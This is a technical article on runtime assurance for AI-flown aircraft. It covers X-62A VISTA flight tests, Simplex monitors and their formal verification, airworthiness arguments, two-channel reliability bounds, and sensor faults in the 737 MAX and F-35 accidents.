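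In-flight simulators usually also have automatic trips, which disconnect the experimental software if a quantity such as wing load passes a preset limit. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy*, credits the X-62A with "30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections" but does not explain how they work, so the article does not show that the aircraft has runtime assurance with a proven backup.

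The difference matters because a trip may test only whether the machine has passed a limit, not whether anyone can still recover it. In the running example, a trip set at 65 metres a second would disconnect the primary controller 169 metres from the wall, but the vehicle would need 211 metres to stop. Such a trip is safe only if its designers set the limit early enough for whatever takes over to recover the machine.

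If a pilot takes over, the designers must also allow for reaction time. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 60 metres a second when its primary controller commands full acceleration, and a human supervisor needs one second to notice and brake. In that second the vehicle travels 65 metres and reaches 70 metres a second, and it then needs another 245 metres to stop. The supervisor can prevent a collision only if the fault begins at least 310 metres from the wall, whereas the automatic monitor can intervene as late as about 192 metres from it. A human may still be the better safeguard against mistakes that develop slowly or that nobody wrote a limit for.

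### Dogfights, simulated missiles and live targets

Learned software flew the X-62A through advanced fighter manoeuvres in 12 tests in December 2022, according to Defense Daily's *AFMC Heralds Advanced Fighter Maneuver Testing of X-62A VISTA Drone*. In 2023, it flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against an ordinary, human-piloted F-16. Soha reports that during 21 test flights the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other, at a combined speed of about 1,900 kilometres an hour. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed would cover 600 metres in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot who took a second to react would have almost no time to turn away.

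The dogfights showed that learned software could manoeuvre a real fighter close to another aircraft. They did not measure how well a fallback would have worked, which would require a record of each automatic or human intervention and of what would have happened without it. A flight on 2 May 2024, with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall in the front seat, did not measure this either. Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, describe the flight as a chance for him to experience the aircraft firsthand.

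A later project, Have Remy, trained software to evade missiles. Engineers from Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division and students from the Test Pilot School developed it in randomised simulations, then flew only the best-performing versions. According to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, the pilots took off themselves and handed over control with a tablet in the cockpit. The missiles were simulated, and the pilots stood by to take over.

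Simulated missiles let engineers test evasion without endangering the crew, but the software gets cleaner information than it would get about a real missile. If engineers choose the policies that perform best in a simulation with a fallback, a policy that relies on the fallback may score as well as one that doesn't, so they would also need to compare the candidates with the fallback off.

In April 2026, the HAVE HEAT test programme replaced some of the simulated information with live sensor data. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet, and an AI agent used the data to steer the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. A safety pilot was aboard, as on all the X-62A's test flights, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

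A manager at Lockheed Martin, which built both the pod and the software, said the flights showed that its AI could use live sensor data "effectively and reliably". But 27 intercepts are too few to support a strong claim about reliability. Even if the safety pilot never had to step in, the true rate at which intervention is needed could still be more than 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The tests are better evidence that the software could handle noisy data from a real sensor at all. They tested the estimate of the target's state more directly than they tested the fallback.

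A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, came closer to testing a fallback. It installed a third party's autonomous agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. If software enforces these rules in flight by overriding the agent, they are a form of runtime assurance. But Kohler does not use that term or say what the aircraft does when the agent proposes a forbidden command. It could reject the command, correct it, or switch the agent off and leave the pilot to recover.

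### VENOM and the unchanged F-16

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft, so the Air Force and DARPA are also adapting ordinary F-16s. They are using the VENOM Autonomy Kit, which connects AI software to the flight controls and mission systems. The first F-16 with the kit had flown by July 2026, two years after the modifications began (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). The flights are part of Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, DARPA's successor to Air Combat Evolution.

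DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said the team had automated the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". This avoids having to recheck changes to that software and gives the pilot a familiar aircraft to return to. But it does not show that the aircraft remains safe under AI control, because software that works correctly will still carry out an unsafe command, such as one to fly into a hill.

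The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. While the AI flies, the pilot is "on the loop", which means supervising and being able to intervene, but not having to approve each command. In Simplex terms, the AI is the primary controller and the pilot is both the monitor and the backup. This is not runtime assurance, because a person has to decide when to use the switch.

On an F-16 with Auto GCAS, that system might serve as an automatic backup to the pilot's supervision. To protect the aircraft, the kit would have to connect to the flight controls in a way that lets Auto GCAS override the AI's commands as it overrides a pilot's, and the Auto GCAS inhibits would have to work when the AI controls the aircraft. This is plausible because the core software is unchanged, but engineers would still need to test it.

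### When several monitors disagree

An autonomous aircraft may have separate monitors for terrain, nearby aircraft and the edge of its permitted airspace, each with its own backup manoeuvre. These manoeuvres can conflict, for example when the terrain monitor triggers a climb while the traffic monitor triggers a descent.

The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, a NASA and Air Force design that Skoog, Hook and Ryan described in 2020, uses a fixed ranking to settle conflicts between safety monitors. Each monitor checks for a different danger, and when more than one is triggered, the ranking determines which one controls the aircraft. If terrain ranks above airspace boundaries, for example, an aircraft in a narrow valley would climb out of its permitted airspace instead of hitting a hillside.

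A fixed ranking is easy to check. Four monitors, each either triggered or not, give 16 combinations, and an engineer can see from the ranking which monitor gets control in each. A learned controller that weighed the dangers might find better compromises, but it would bring back the verification problem the fallback is meant to avoid.

The ranking determines which monitor takes control, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting manoeuvre avoids the dangers the other monitors track. Suppose two aircraft are closing at 400 metres a second, and the traffic monitor calculates that it can wait two more seconds before turning. If the terrain monitor then takes control for three seconds, the turn will start too late. The traffic monitor's safety proof assumed that its backup would be available when needed. To restore the guarantee, designers would have to make the traffic monitor act at least three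 seconds earlier, when the aircraft are 1,200 metres further apart, or calculate a safe set for both dangers together.

A fixed order can also give the wrong answer when one danger is more urgent than another. A terrain monitor with a generous buffer may call for a climb before it is urgent, and the ranking would still put that climb ahead of avoiding an imminent collision with another aircraft. A safety filter can avoid some of these conflicts by looking for one command that satisfies every limit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* used a filter for this reason, instead of giving each violation its own reaction. But when no command satisfies every limit, the designer still needs a ranking or some other rule for choosing which limit to break.

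### Aircraft with no pilot on board

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside its crewed fighters. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* gives a planned fleet of more than a thousand, and argues that using an aircraft like the X-62A is too expensive and slow for that scale. Test results from the X-62A and the VENOM F-16s will apply only partly to the uncrewed jets, because the test aircraft have a pilot on board who can take over.

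The Air Force intends to keep mission autonomy separate from flight control in these aircraft. It uses a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so it can replace the mission software without rebuilding the flight control software.

Separating mission software from flight control software can limit the damage from a software fault, and it provides a natural place for a monitor, between the decision and its execution. The separation is not runtime assurance by itself. If the mission software commands the aircraft to fly east at 300 metres towards a 400-metre hill, flight control software that only keeps the aircraft stable and within its structural limits will fly it into the hill. Preventing the collision also requires a monitor and a backup manoeuvre.

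On an uncrewed aircraft, other software or people also have to do the safety pilot's work. On the X-62A, the pilot notices unexpected behaviour, disconnects the software, recovers the aircraft and flies it home. A recovery controller like Auto GCAS does only part of this, so an uncrewed aircraft that disconnects its mission software needs a reversionary controller that can at least fly to a safe place and land.

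A remote operator could make some of these decisions, but more slowly than a pilot on board. In the running example, if the data link adds half a second to the supervisor's one-second reaction, the supervisor can prevent a collision only if the fault begins at least 383 metres from the wall, instead of 310. If the link fails, the supervisor cannot help. Automatic limits therefore have to handle fast dangers and the loss of the link, while the operator deals with slower problems.

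The separation between levels also matters when investigating an accident. An uncrewed aircraft may crash because its flight control software had the wrong weight, because its mission software chose a bad route, or because a monitor failed to act or acted wrongly. Only a monitor error is direct evidence of how well an existing fallback works, although the other causes may show where one was missing. Investigators would need recordings of the mission software's commands, the monitor's decisions and the movements of the control surfaces to tell these cases apart.

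## How the fallback is verified, certified and credited with reliability

A fallback spares engineers from verifying the primary controller only if they can verify the monitor and the backup. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues ask who checks the checker. Any monitor added to watch the first would itself need checking, so designers try to make the monitor simple enough to verify directly, often with a mathematical proof.

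### Checking one switching rule

Verification starts with a requirement, and an ordinary sentence such as "brake in time to avoid the wall" is too vague to check. A formal specification expresses the requirement in a notation with only one meaning. For the vehicle in the running example, whose brakes can slow it by 10 metres a second every second, it could read:

- The distance *d* is never less than zero.
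- If the primary controller's command would lead to a state with *v*² ≤ 20*d* one cycle later, send that command.
- Otherwise, send full braking.

An engineer writing even this much has to decide which part of the vehicle to measure *d* from, and whether a state exactly on the limit counts as safe. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues quotes a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

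In model checking, software examines every state that a model of the system can reach and reports any path to a forbidden one. Suppose the engineers latch the monitor, so that after a takeover the backup keeps control until the vehicle has stopped. This logic involves three yes-or-no facts, which give eight combinations: whether the backup has control, whether the vehicle has stopped, and whether the primary controller's command passes the test. In one combination, the backup has control, the vehicle has stopped against the wall, and the primary controller's command fails the test. The release rule still returns control to the primary controller, which drives the vehicle into the wall. The engineers can fix this by also requiring the command to pass the test before control returns. A careful reader could find this mistake among eight combinations, but a monitor with 30 such facts has over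 a billion.

The model checker treats the test as either true or false, so it cannot show that *v*² ≤ 20*d* is the right test. Distance and speed have infinitely many possible values, and covering them all takes a proof. In theorem proving, an engineer constructs the proof and software checks every step. The monitor tests the state only at the end of each cycle, so the proof must also rule out a collision between checks. Let *h* = 20*d* − *v*². Under a constant acceleration *u*, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(10 + *u*). This rate is never positive, because the vehicle is moving towards the wall and *u* cannot be below −10. So if *h* is at least zero at the end of a cycle, both *h* and *d* were at least zero throughout it. A theorem prover would not accept this argument until the engineer had stated that the vehicle never rolls backwards, a condition that is easy to leave out on paper.

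Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers verify the components of a system separately. For each component, they write down what it needs from its surroundings and what it provides if those needs are met.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Clear air | Readings at most 1 metre too long |
| Brakes | Dry road | Braking of 10 m/s² |
| Monitor | Readings at most 1 metre too long, braking of 10 m/s² | The vehicle stays in the safe set |

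The monitor subtracts a metre from every reading so that its guarantee holds. If someone later fits a cheaper sensor that can read 2 metres too long, the table shows the mismatch before anyone drives the vehicle. No component guarantees clear air or a dry road, so the safety of the whole system still depends on both.

Engineers can apply these methods to the algorithm or to the software that implements it, but a proof about the algorithm does not rule out a programming mistake.

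### What NASA's Simplex proof covers

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center use the theorem prover PVS to prove a general theorem about the Simplex architecture. Their model combines continuous motion with discrete switching and treats the primary controller as a black box. It includes a monitor that checks at intervals of no more than *τ* seconds.

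To use the theorem, a designer supplies three conditions. *S* is the safety limit. *M* is the condition under which the primary controller may keep control. *G* is the condition that must hold when the backup takes over. The theorem states that the system always satisfies *S* if the designer can prove the following:

1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
2. While the primary controller is in control and the monitor is checking on time, *S* holds, and *G* holds whenever *M* does not.
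3. Starting from *G*, the backup maintains *S* for as long as it is in control.

For the approaching vehicle, *S* is *d* ≥ 0 and *G* is *v*² ≤ 20*d*. *M* has to be stricter than *G*, because the primary controller may accelerate fully until the next check. With checks every 0.1 seconds, *M* works out as

*v*² + 4*v* + 2 ≤ 20*d*.

At 60 metres a second, this lets the primary controller stay in control until about 192 metres from the wall. With checks every 0.2 seconds, the limit rises to about 204 metres, so a monitor that starts at 200 metres would have to trigger braking immediately.

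A version of the theorem for monitors that return control adds a fourth condition, that the backup returns control only when *M* holds. A separate rule helps a designer show that the backup can restore *M* when it no longer holds. This rule shows that at least one possible run restores *M*, but not that every run will.

Slagel and colleagues apply the theorems to mathematical models of three drone tasks. In one, a drone dodges sideways around another that is coming straight at it. If the drone has to move *D* metres sideways with acceleration *A*, it needs √(2*D*/*A*) seconds. Both drones may be flying at the top speed *V*, so *M* requires a gap of more than

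*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)).

The gap is 94 metres for a 10-metre sidestep at an acceleration of 5 m/s², a top speed of 20 m/s and checks every 0.1 seconds.

In another task, the backup keeps an aircraft inside a circular airspace by turning left until the nose points at the centre and then flying straight. The proof requires a minimum size for the inner circle where the primary controller may fly, because in a smaller one the aircraft could circle the centre forever without pointing at it.

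The printed formula for the third task, in which one drone follows another, appears to be wrong. Suppose the follower can close at up to 20 m/s and brake at 5 m/s². The formula requires 40 metres beyond the minimum spacing if the monitor checks continuously, but only 37.5 metres if it checks once a second. A monitor that checks less often needs more room, in this case 60 metres. A misprint is more likely than a false proof, because the theorem prover should have rejected an invalid step. An engineer who copied the printed formula into flight software would still have an unsafe monitor.

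The designer still has to choose *S*, *M* and *G* and prove the theorem's conditions for the aircraft's actual motion, which is most of the work. The three examples involve motion in one or two dimensions, without wind, and the monitor has exact data for every position. Slagel and colleagues also leave aside the difficulties of putting such a monitor into an industrial system, where the flight computer has to run the right code and finish each check on time.

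### Hazards that the fallback adds

A proof shows that a system satisfies the stated conditions, but not that those are all the conditions that matter. Engineers use hazard analysis to search for missing conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) presents such an analysis for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash.

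In Have Leash, a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft, while a safety filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range. The wingman would be the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, with a safety pilot on board. Both the X-62A and the Learjet have automatic trips that disconnect the experimental software if the aircraft exceeds set limits. These limits are tighter than the aircraft's full flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

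In this method, analysts consider how each signal between components could cause harm. A signal may be missing or wrong for the situation, arrive too early or too late, or last too long or not long enough. The table gives some results for the signal from the filter to the flight controls.

| Hazard from the filter | Possible cause | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|
| It sends an unsafe command | A false position report, or flight conditions it was not designed for | Check inputs against recent values and the aircraft's limits; design for the whole permitted envelope |
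| The flight controls misread its command | Different units at each end | Agree on units and data format |
| Its command arrives late | The calculation overruns, or clocks drift apart | Finish within part of each cycle; share one clock |
| It sends no command | No safe command exists, or data is lost | Alert the pilot, who takes over |
| Its evasive manoeuvre sets off the automatic trips | The designers did not allow for the narrower envelope | Keep every correction inside that envelope |

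A mistake in units could be serious. If the filter commands a speed of 506 feet per second (300 knots) and the flight controls read the number as knots, the aircraft will try to fly almost 70 per cent too fast.

The filter can also create a danger while working as specified. It has no information about jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so a correction that avoids a collision could steer the wingman into that air, where it might lose control. Under the analysis, the safety pilot must handle this hazard and must know that the filter does not protect against it.

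Pilots or engineers on board can switch the filter on and off and enter new boundaries during flight. If they switch it on when the wingman is already too close to the lead, there may be no safe command. The designers therefore need an interface that checks the situation before the filter turns on and warns the crew. This check establishes the starting condition of the NASA theorem, and the rest of the proof applies only if that condition holds.

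If the network sends no command, the proposed filter reuses the last one, or continues the current manoeuvre if there has never been one. This gives the filter something to correct, but the old command may no longer suit the situation.

In the Have Leash analysis, Hobbs and colleagues identify hazards without estimating how likely they are. They leave designers to set the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms. They also assume daylight, good weather, no enemy and no other traffic nearby except a photography aircraft. The safety pilot, whom an uncrewed aircraft would not have, is the last protection against many of the hazards, including a filter that fails or finds no safe command.

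### Making the case for airworthiness

Someone then has to persuade an airworthiness authority that this evidence is enough. For civil use, ASTM International published the standard F3269-21 in 2021. Its title describes methods to "safely bound behavior of aircraft systems containing complex functions" by runtime assurance, so the standard concerns limiting what complex software can make an aircraft do rather than directly verifying that software. NASA published preliminary recommendations on runtime assurance in 2023. Slagel and colleagues describe both documents as guidance for practitioners.

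The US military's airworthiness criteria are in a 2014 handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) say the handbook implicitly assumes that engineers can verify the control function itself. They looked for a way to meet its criteria with a neural network behind a safety filter.

Rowanhill and colleagues examined sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the listed methods. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for an evaluation showing that the software does not contribute to hazardous events. Criterion 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify every function of the computer system. For both, they proposed an assurance argument, a tree in which each claim rests on narrower claims below it and the lowest claims rest on evidence.

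The claim at the top is that the network and filter together keep the aircraft safe even when the network issues an unsafe command. They define a safe command as one that keeps the aircraft within its safety limits now and for as long as the system remains in control, if the aircraft carries it out correctly. The main supporting claims are these:

- Every command from the network passes through the filter, and the filter releases only commands that satisfy the safety limits.
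- The filter's algorithm is reliable and fast enough. If the present state satisfies the barrier functions, a command exists that will satisfy them in the next cycle too.
- The designers have derived a correct barrier function for each limit, and the filter can satisfy all of them together.
- The specification and safety requirements exclude faults in the way engineers have built the system.

Simulations of typical and extreme situations support the top claim directly, but cannot establish it for a complex network.

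The barrier functions need the most detailed evidence. The last column of the table applies some of that evidence to the vehicle approaching the wall.

| Claim | Evidence | For the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The safety limit is correct | Specification, peer review, official sign-off | Distance may not fall below zero |
| The model of motion is good enough | Analysis, more detailed simulation | Brakes behave as modelled at every speed |
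| The disturbance limits are good enough | Table of limits, published work, expert review | Weakest braking on a wet road |
| The barrier function follows from the limit | Mathematical derivation, expert review | *h* = 20*d* − *v*² |
| The response is correct in extreme cases | Case analysis, plots of the motion | A start at the edge of the safe set |

Rowanhill and colleagues say the whole argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, although their breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is 11 proofs and other mathematical analyses. Six items are reviews by peers or experts, so the argument still depends partly on judgement. The breakdown has no separate category for flight tests.

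The argument meets criterion 14.3.3 only for hazards that the filter's limits cover. If nobody has written a limit for jet wash, 51 satisfactory pieces of evidence will not show that the aircraft avoids it. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse many other parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. Their argument is for an abstract design, so a real project would have to collect the evidence for its own aircraft and convince the authority to accept this method. A switching monitor would need a substantially different argument.

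### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

An authority may also want to know how often the network and fallback will both fail. If each fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000, multiplying the two rates to get one in a million is valid only if the failures are independent. They usually are not, because situations that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 1 per cent of dangerous situations are hard, and each system fails in 10 per cent of the hard ones, independently of the other, and never in the rest. Each system then fails in one dangerous situation in 1,000. Both fail in 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, of hard situations, which is one dangerous situation in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

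The general formula adds a term to the product:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the separate failure rates, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are each system's chance of failing in a particular kind of situation. The covariance measures how far these two chances rise and fall together from one kind of situation to another. In the example it is 0.000099, while the product *p*₁*p*₂ is 0.000001. Engineers can estimate *p*₁ and *p*₂ by testing each system, but this does not give them the covariance. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites several experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently.

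### Crediting a simple fallback with possible perfection

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for a complex system paired with a very simple one. One of them had helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs shutting down. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

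For the simple channel, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect instead of how often it fails. A perfect channel is one that would never have a critical failure, however long it operated. If *p*A is the complex channel's chance of failing on a demand and *p*B is the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

With assumed values of 1 in 1,000 for *p*A and 1 in 100 for *p*B, the chance of failure is at most 1 in 100,000.

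If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. If that channel is imperfect, the proof assumes the worst case, in which it fails whenever the complex channel does. The system then fails only when the simple channel is imperfect and the complex channel fails. For known values of *p*A and *p*B, these events are independent, because perfection is a property of the channel as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. A situation hard enough to defeat the complex channel therefore gives no information about whether the simple channel contains a fault.

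In an aircraft with runtime assurance, the network is the complex channel, and the monitor and backup together are the simple channel. A demand is a situation that will end in an accident unless one of the two channels handles it correctly.

When every aircraft in a fleet carries the same fallback, the 1 in 100 chance of a design fault applies to the whole fleet at once. Under the worst-case assumption, there is a 99 per cent chance that the fallback never fails through a design fault in any aircraft, and a 1 per cent chance that every aircraft has the same fault and crashes in one in 1,000 dangerous situations. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* that a probability of imperfection can also help estimate the chance that a system goes its whole life without failing.

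### What the bound assumes

The value of *p*A has to come from tests that match real operation. Littlewood and Rushby think such tests can support values down to about 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Engineers would have to repeat these tests after retraining the network, even though the fallback has not changed.

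Combat may also differ from the tests. If an unfamiliar situation makes the network fail every time, *p*A is 1 and the bound equals the probability that the fallback is imperfect, which is 1 in 100. The network's good record elsewhere does not lower that bound.

The value of *p*B is harder to justify. In principle, it is the proportion of faulty programs among all those that the same development process might have produced for the same problem, but assessors have to judge it from the specification, proofs and tests. If verification finds a single fault, assessors can no longer claim that the channel is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say the engineers must then replace all of it.

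Simplicity is therefore valuable, because assessors might believe that a monitor with one inequality and a fixed braking manoeuvre is perfect, but they are unlikely to believe this of a neural network trained to estimate the safe set. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, considers a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

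Both channels can also fail for a shared reason, such as a common sensor or a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability *C* that such a fault exists, and by assuming that the system then always fails. The chance of failure becomes at most about

*C* + *p*A × *p*B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*. In the example, this doubles the bound to 1 in 50,000. Cutting the chance that the fallback is imperfect tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, would reduce the bound only to about 1 in 91,000, because the shared faults would remain. The suggested value also assumes that the two channels share little or no equipment, but a network and its monitor may well use the same state estimate. The formula leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers have to add separately.

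### When a better network weakens the monitor

The proof of a fallback remains valid when engineers retrain the network, but a measured success rate may not. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) describe how further training can improve the network but reduce the monitor's coverage, which is the proportion of the network's dangerous errors that the monitor catches.

Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous errors in 1,000 flying hours and the monitor catches 99 of them. Further training reduces the errors to 20, mostly by removing obvious ones that the monitor would have caught anyway. If the monitor catches only 15 of the remaining 20, five get through instead of one, so the aircraft is five times more dangerous even though the network makes one-fifth as many errors.

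Training can raise the actual risk even though the network makes fewer errors. This can happen only when the monitor has a fault or one of the guarantee's premises fails, since a perfect monitor would catch every error before and after training. The Littlewood and Rushby bound still holds because it assumes that an imperfect monitor catches nothing, but it falls as the network makes fewer errors, even when the actual risk rises. Engineers who want to claim a particular coverage for the monitor therefore have to measure it again with each new network.

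### The cost of nuisance activations

The bound described so far covers accidents that the fallback fails to prevent, but the fallback can also cause accidents by intervening when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby call this a failure of commission and extend their analysis to it. They point out that letting either of two channels trigger a safety action makes missed actions less likely but may make unnecessary ones more likely. An unnecessary shutdown still leaves a reactor in a safe state, but an aircraft that pulls up suddenly in close formation may hit its neighbour.

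Suppose an aircraft flown by a network would crash once in 100,000 flying hours without a fallback. A monitor that prevents 99 per cent of these crashes leaves one crash in 10 million hours. If the monitor also causes one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a crash, it adds one crash in a million hours. The aircraft is still about nine times safer than without the fallback, but most of its remaining crashes come from nuisance activations.

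If engineers later improve the network so that the aircraft would crash only once in 10 million hours without the fallback, the nuisance activations will still cause one crash in a million hours. The aircraft will then crash about ten times as often with the fallback as without it.

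## When the monitor's measurements are wrong

The monitor in the running example uses a sensor reading of the vehicle's distance from the wall, not the true distance. Suppose the sensor reads 10 metres too long, so it starts at 200 metres when the wall is 190 metres away. As before, the monitor allows one cycle of full acceleration. The vehicle is then moving at 61 metres a second and the sensor reads 193.95 metres, so the monitor begins full braking with an apparent margin of 7.9 metres.

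The true distance is 183.95 metres, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 6.5 metres a second (the square root of 61² − 20 × 183.95). The monitor applied its rule correctly and the brakes worked as modelled. But the proof assumes that the monitor has the true state, and its distance measurement was wrong by 10 metres.

An error in the measured speed can do similar harm. If the speed reading is 1 metre a second too low, the calculated stopping distance is about 6 metres too short at 60 metres a second, but only about 2 metres too short at 20.

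### Designing for a known error

If the designers know that the sensor never overstates the distance by more than 10 metres, the monitor can subtract 10 metres from every reading. It then blocks the first cycle of acceleration, and the vehicle stops 10 metres short of the wall. If the sensor is accurate, the vehicle stops 20 metres short, and the monitor has intervened one cycle earlier than necessary.

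*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a theoretical paper on when people are justified in relying on AI systems, includes a theorem that no monitor can safely do better with the same information. A guard, a component that permits or refuses an event, has to make the same decision in every situation that produces the same observation. The most permissive safe guard therefore accepts an event only if it would be acceptable in all of those situations. For the vehicle, a reading of 200 metres could mean any true distance from 190 to 200 metres. One cycle of full acceleration is safe only at 192.1 metres or more, so the guard has to refuse that acceleration.

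A second sensor can change the decision. Suppose it is accurate to within 2 metres and reads 199 metres. The wall is then at least 197 metres away, so the guard can allow the acceleration. Better measurements can therefore reduce nuisance activations as well as collisions.

The theorem applies to a set of situations that the designers supply. If they leave out one that can happen, such as a sensor reading 30 metres too long, the guard may permit a command that causes a crash. Including situations that can never happen only makes the guard more cautious than it needs to be.

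### Errors that look plausible

A monitor can also compare each reading with the one before. At a steady 60 metres a second, the distance should fall by 6 metres in each 0.1-second cycle. The table shows which faults a check would catch if it rejected any discrepancy over 1 metre.

| Sensor fault | Change in the reading per cycle (m) | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at one value | 0 | Yes |
| Sudden jump of 50 metres | +44 | Yes |
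| Constant error of 10 metres | −6 | No |
| Error growing by 0.5 metres a second | −5.95 | No |

Without such a check, a stuck sensor can be worse than a constant error. Suppose the sensor works until it reads 193.95 metres and then sticks. An unlatched monitor brakes for one cycle, which slows the vehicle from 61 to 60 metres a second. Because the speed is lower and the distance reading has not changed, the monitor then permits another cycle of acceleration. The vehicle alternates between the two speeds until it hits the wall at about 60 metres a second. A latched monitor would avoid the collision because, after one correct decision to brake, it keeps braking until the vehicle has stopped.

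Slowly growing errors are especially concerning in satellite navigation. Jamming masks the satellites' weak signals with noise, so the receiver can't determine its position. The aircraft can continue on inertial navigation, but a typical inertial system drifts by roughly one nautical mile an hour, or half a metre a second. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver still reports a position, but the wrong one.

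An aircraft can compare its satellite position with its inertial one, which should expose a sudden false jump. But if the false position moves away from the true one at half a metre a second, the difference looks like ordinary inertial drift. After ten minutes the error is about 300 metres, enough to make a monitor use the terrain height from the wrong side of a ridge. A radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, would help over hills, because the measured heights would stop matching the terrain map. It would help little over the sea or a plain, where the heights would match the map almost anywhere.

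### One fault, several safeguards

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose the vehicle's primary controller already brakes at the last safe moment by itself. If it uses the same distance sensor as the monitor, a reading 10 metres too long makes both brake too late, so the monitor gives no protection against this fault. Four aircraft losses, none involving a learned controller, illustrate different versions of the problem.

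The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack. Like a monitor that triggers a backup manoeuvre, it could override the pilots on the basis of a measurement. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed several causes, including a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor, gaps in pilot training and reporting, flaws in MCAS's design and poor oversight of its certification. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes one of the nine contributing factors the investigators identified, that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

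Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, again killing everyone on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, preliminary investigations found that MCAS had activated in response to erroneous angle-of-attack information. The first two safety issues that the US FAA (2021) listed for the aircraft were that MCAS used a single sensor and that it could reset and issue repeated commands. A system that resets while its sensor is still wrong will repeat the error, as the unlatched monitor does with its stuck sensor.

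In the 737 MAX, the faulty measurement made the automatic system override pilots who were not trying to climb too steeply. The design depended on the crew to recognise this and stop it. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said that the crews in both accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". The NTSB examined these assumptions in a separate report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). An uncrewed aircraft would lack even the imperfect safeguard of a crew on board.

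Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and does not act when they disagree. This protects against one bad sensor, but not against a disturbance that affects every sensor.

### The F-35 at Hill: four sensors in one wake

An F-35A crashed while landing at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on 19 October 2022. Air Combat Command valued the aircraft at about $166.3 million. The aircraft measured the airflow around it with a probe and a flush port on each side. Software combined these measurements with motion data to estimate the flight conditions, including the angle of attack. The flight control software used the estimate to calculate how far to move the control surfaces.

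The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) reconstructs the accident from the flight recorder. The pilot was 3,000 to 4,000 feet behind another F-35, although the conditions called for 9,000 feet. He flew through the other aircraft's turbulent wake for about three seconds, which disturbed the pressure at all four sensors at once. The software excluded the left probe and warned the pilot. The right probe's readings then moved in and out of the permitted range several times.

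Each time this happened, the software switched from its primary data to a backup source, then switched back when the right probe's readings became acceptable again. To prevent sudden movements of the control surfaces, it added a correction to the aircraft's internal model at every switch. Each correction would normally fade over four seconds, but the switches came too quickly for this, so the corrections added up.

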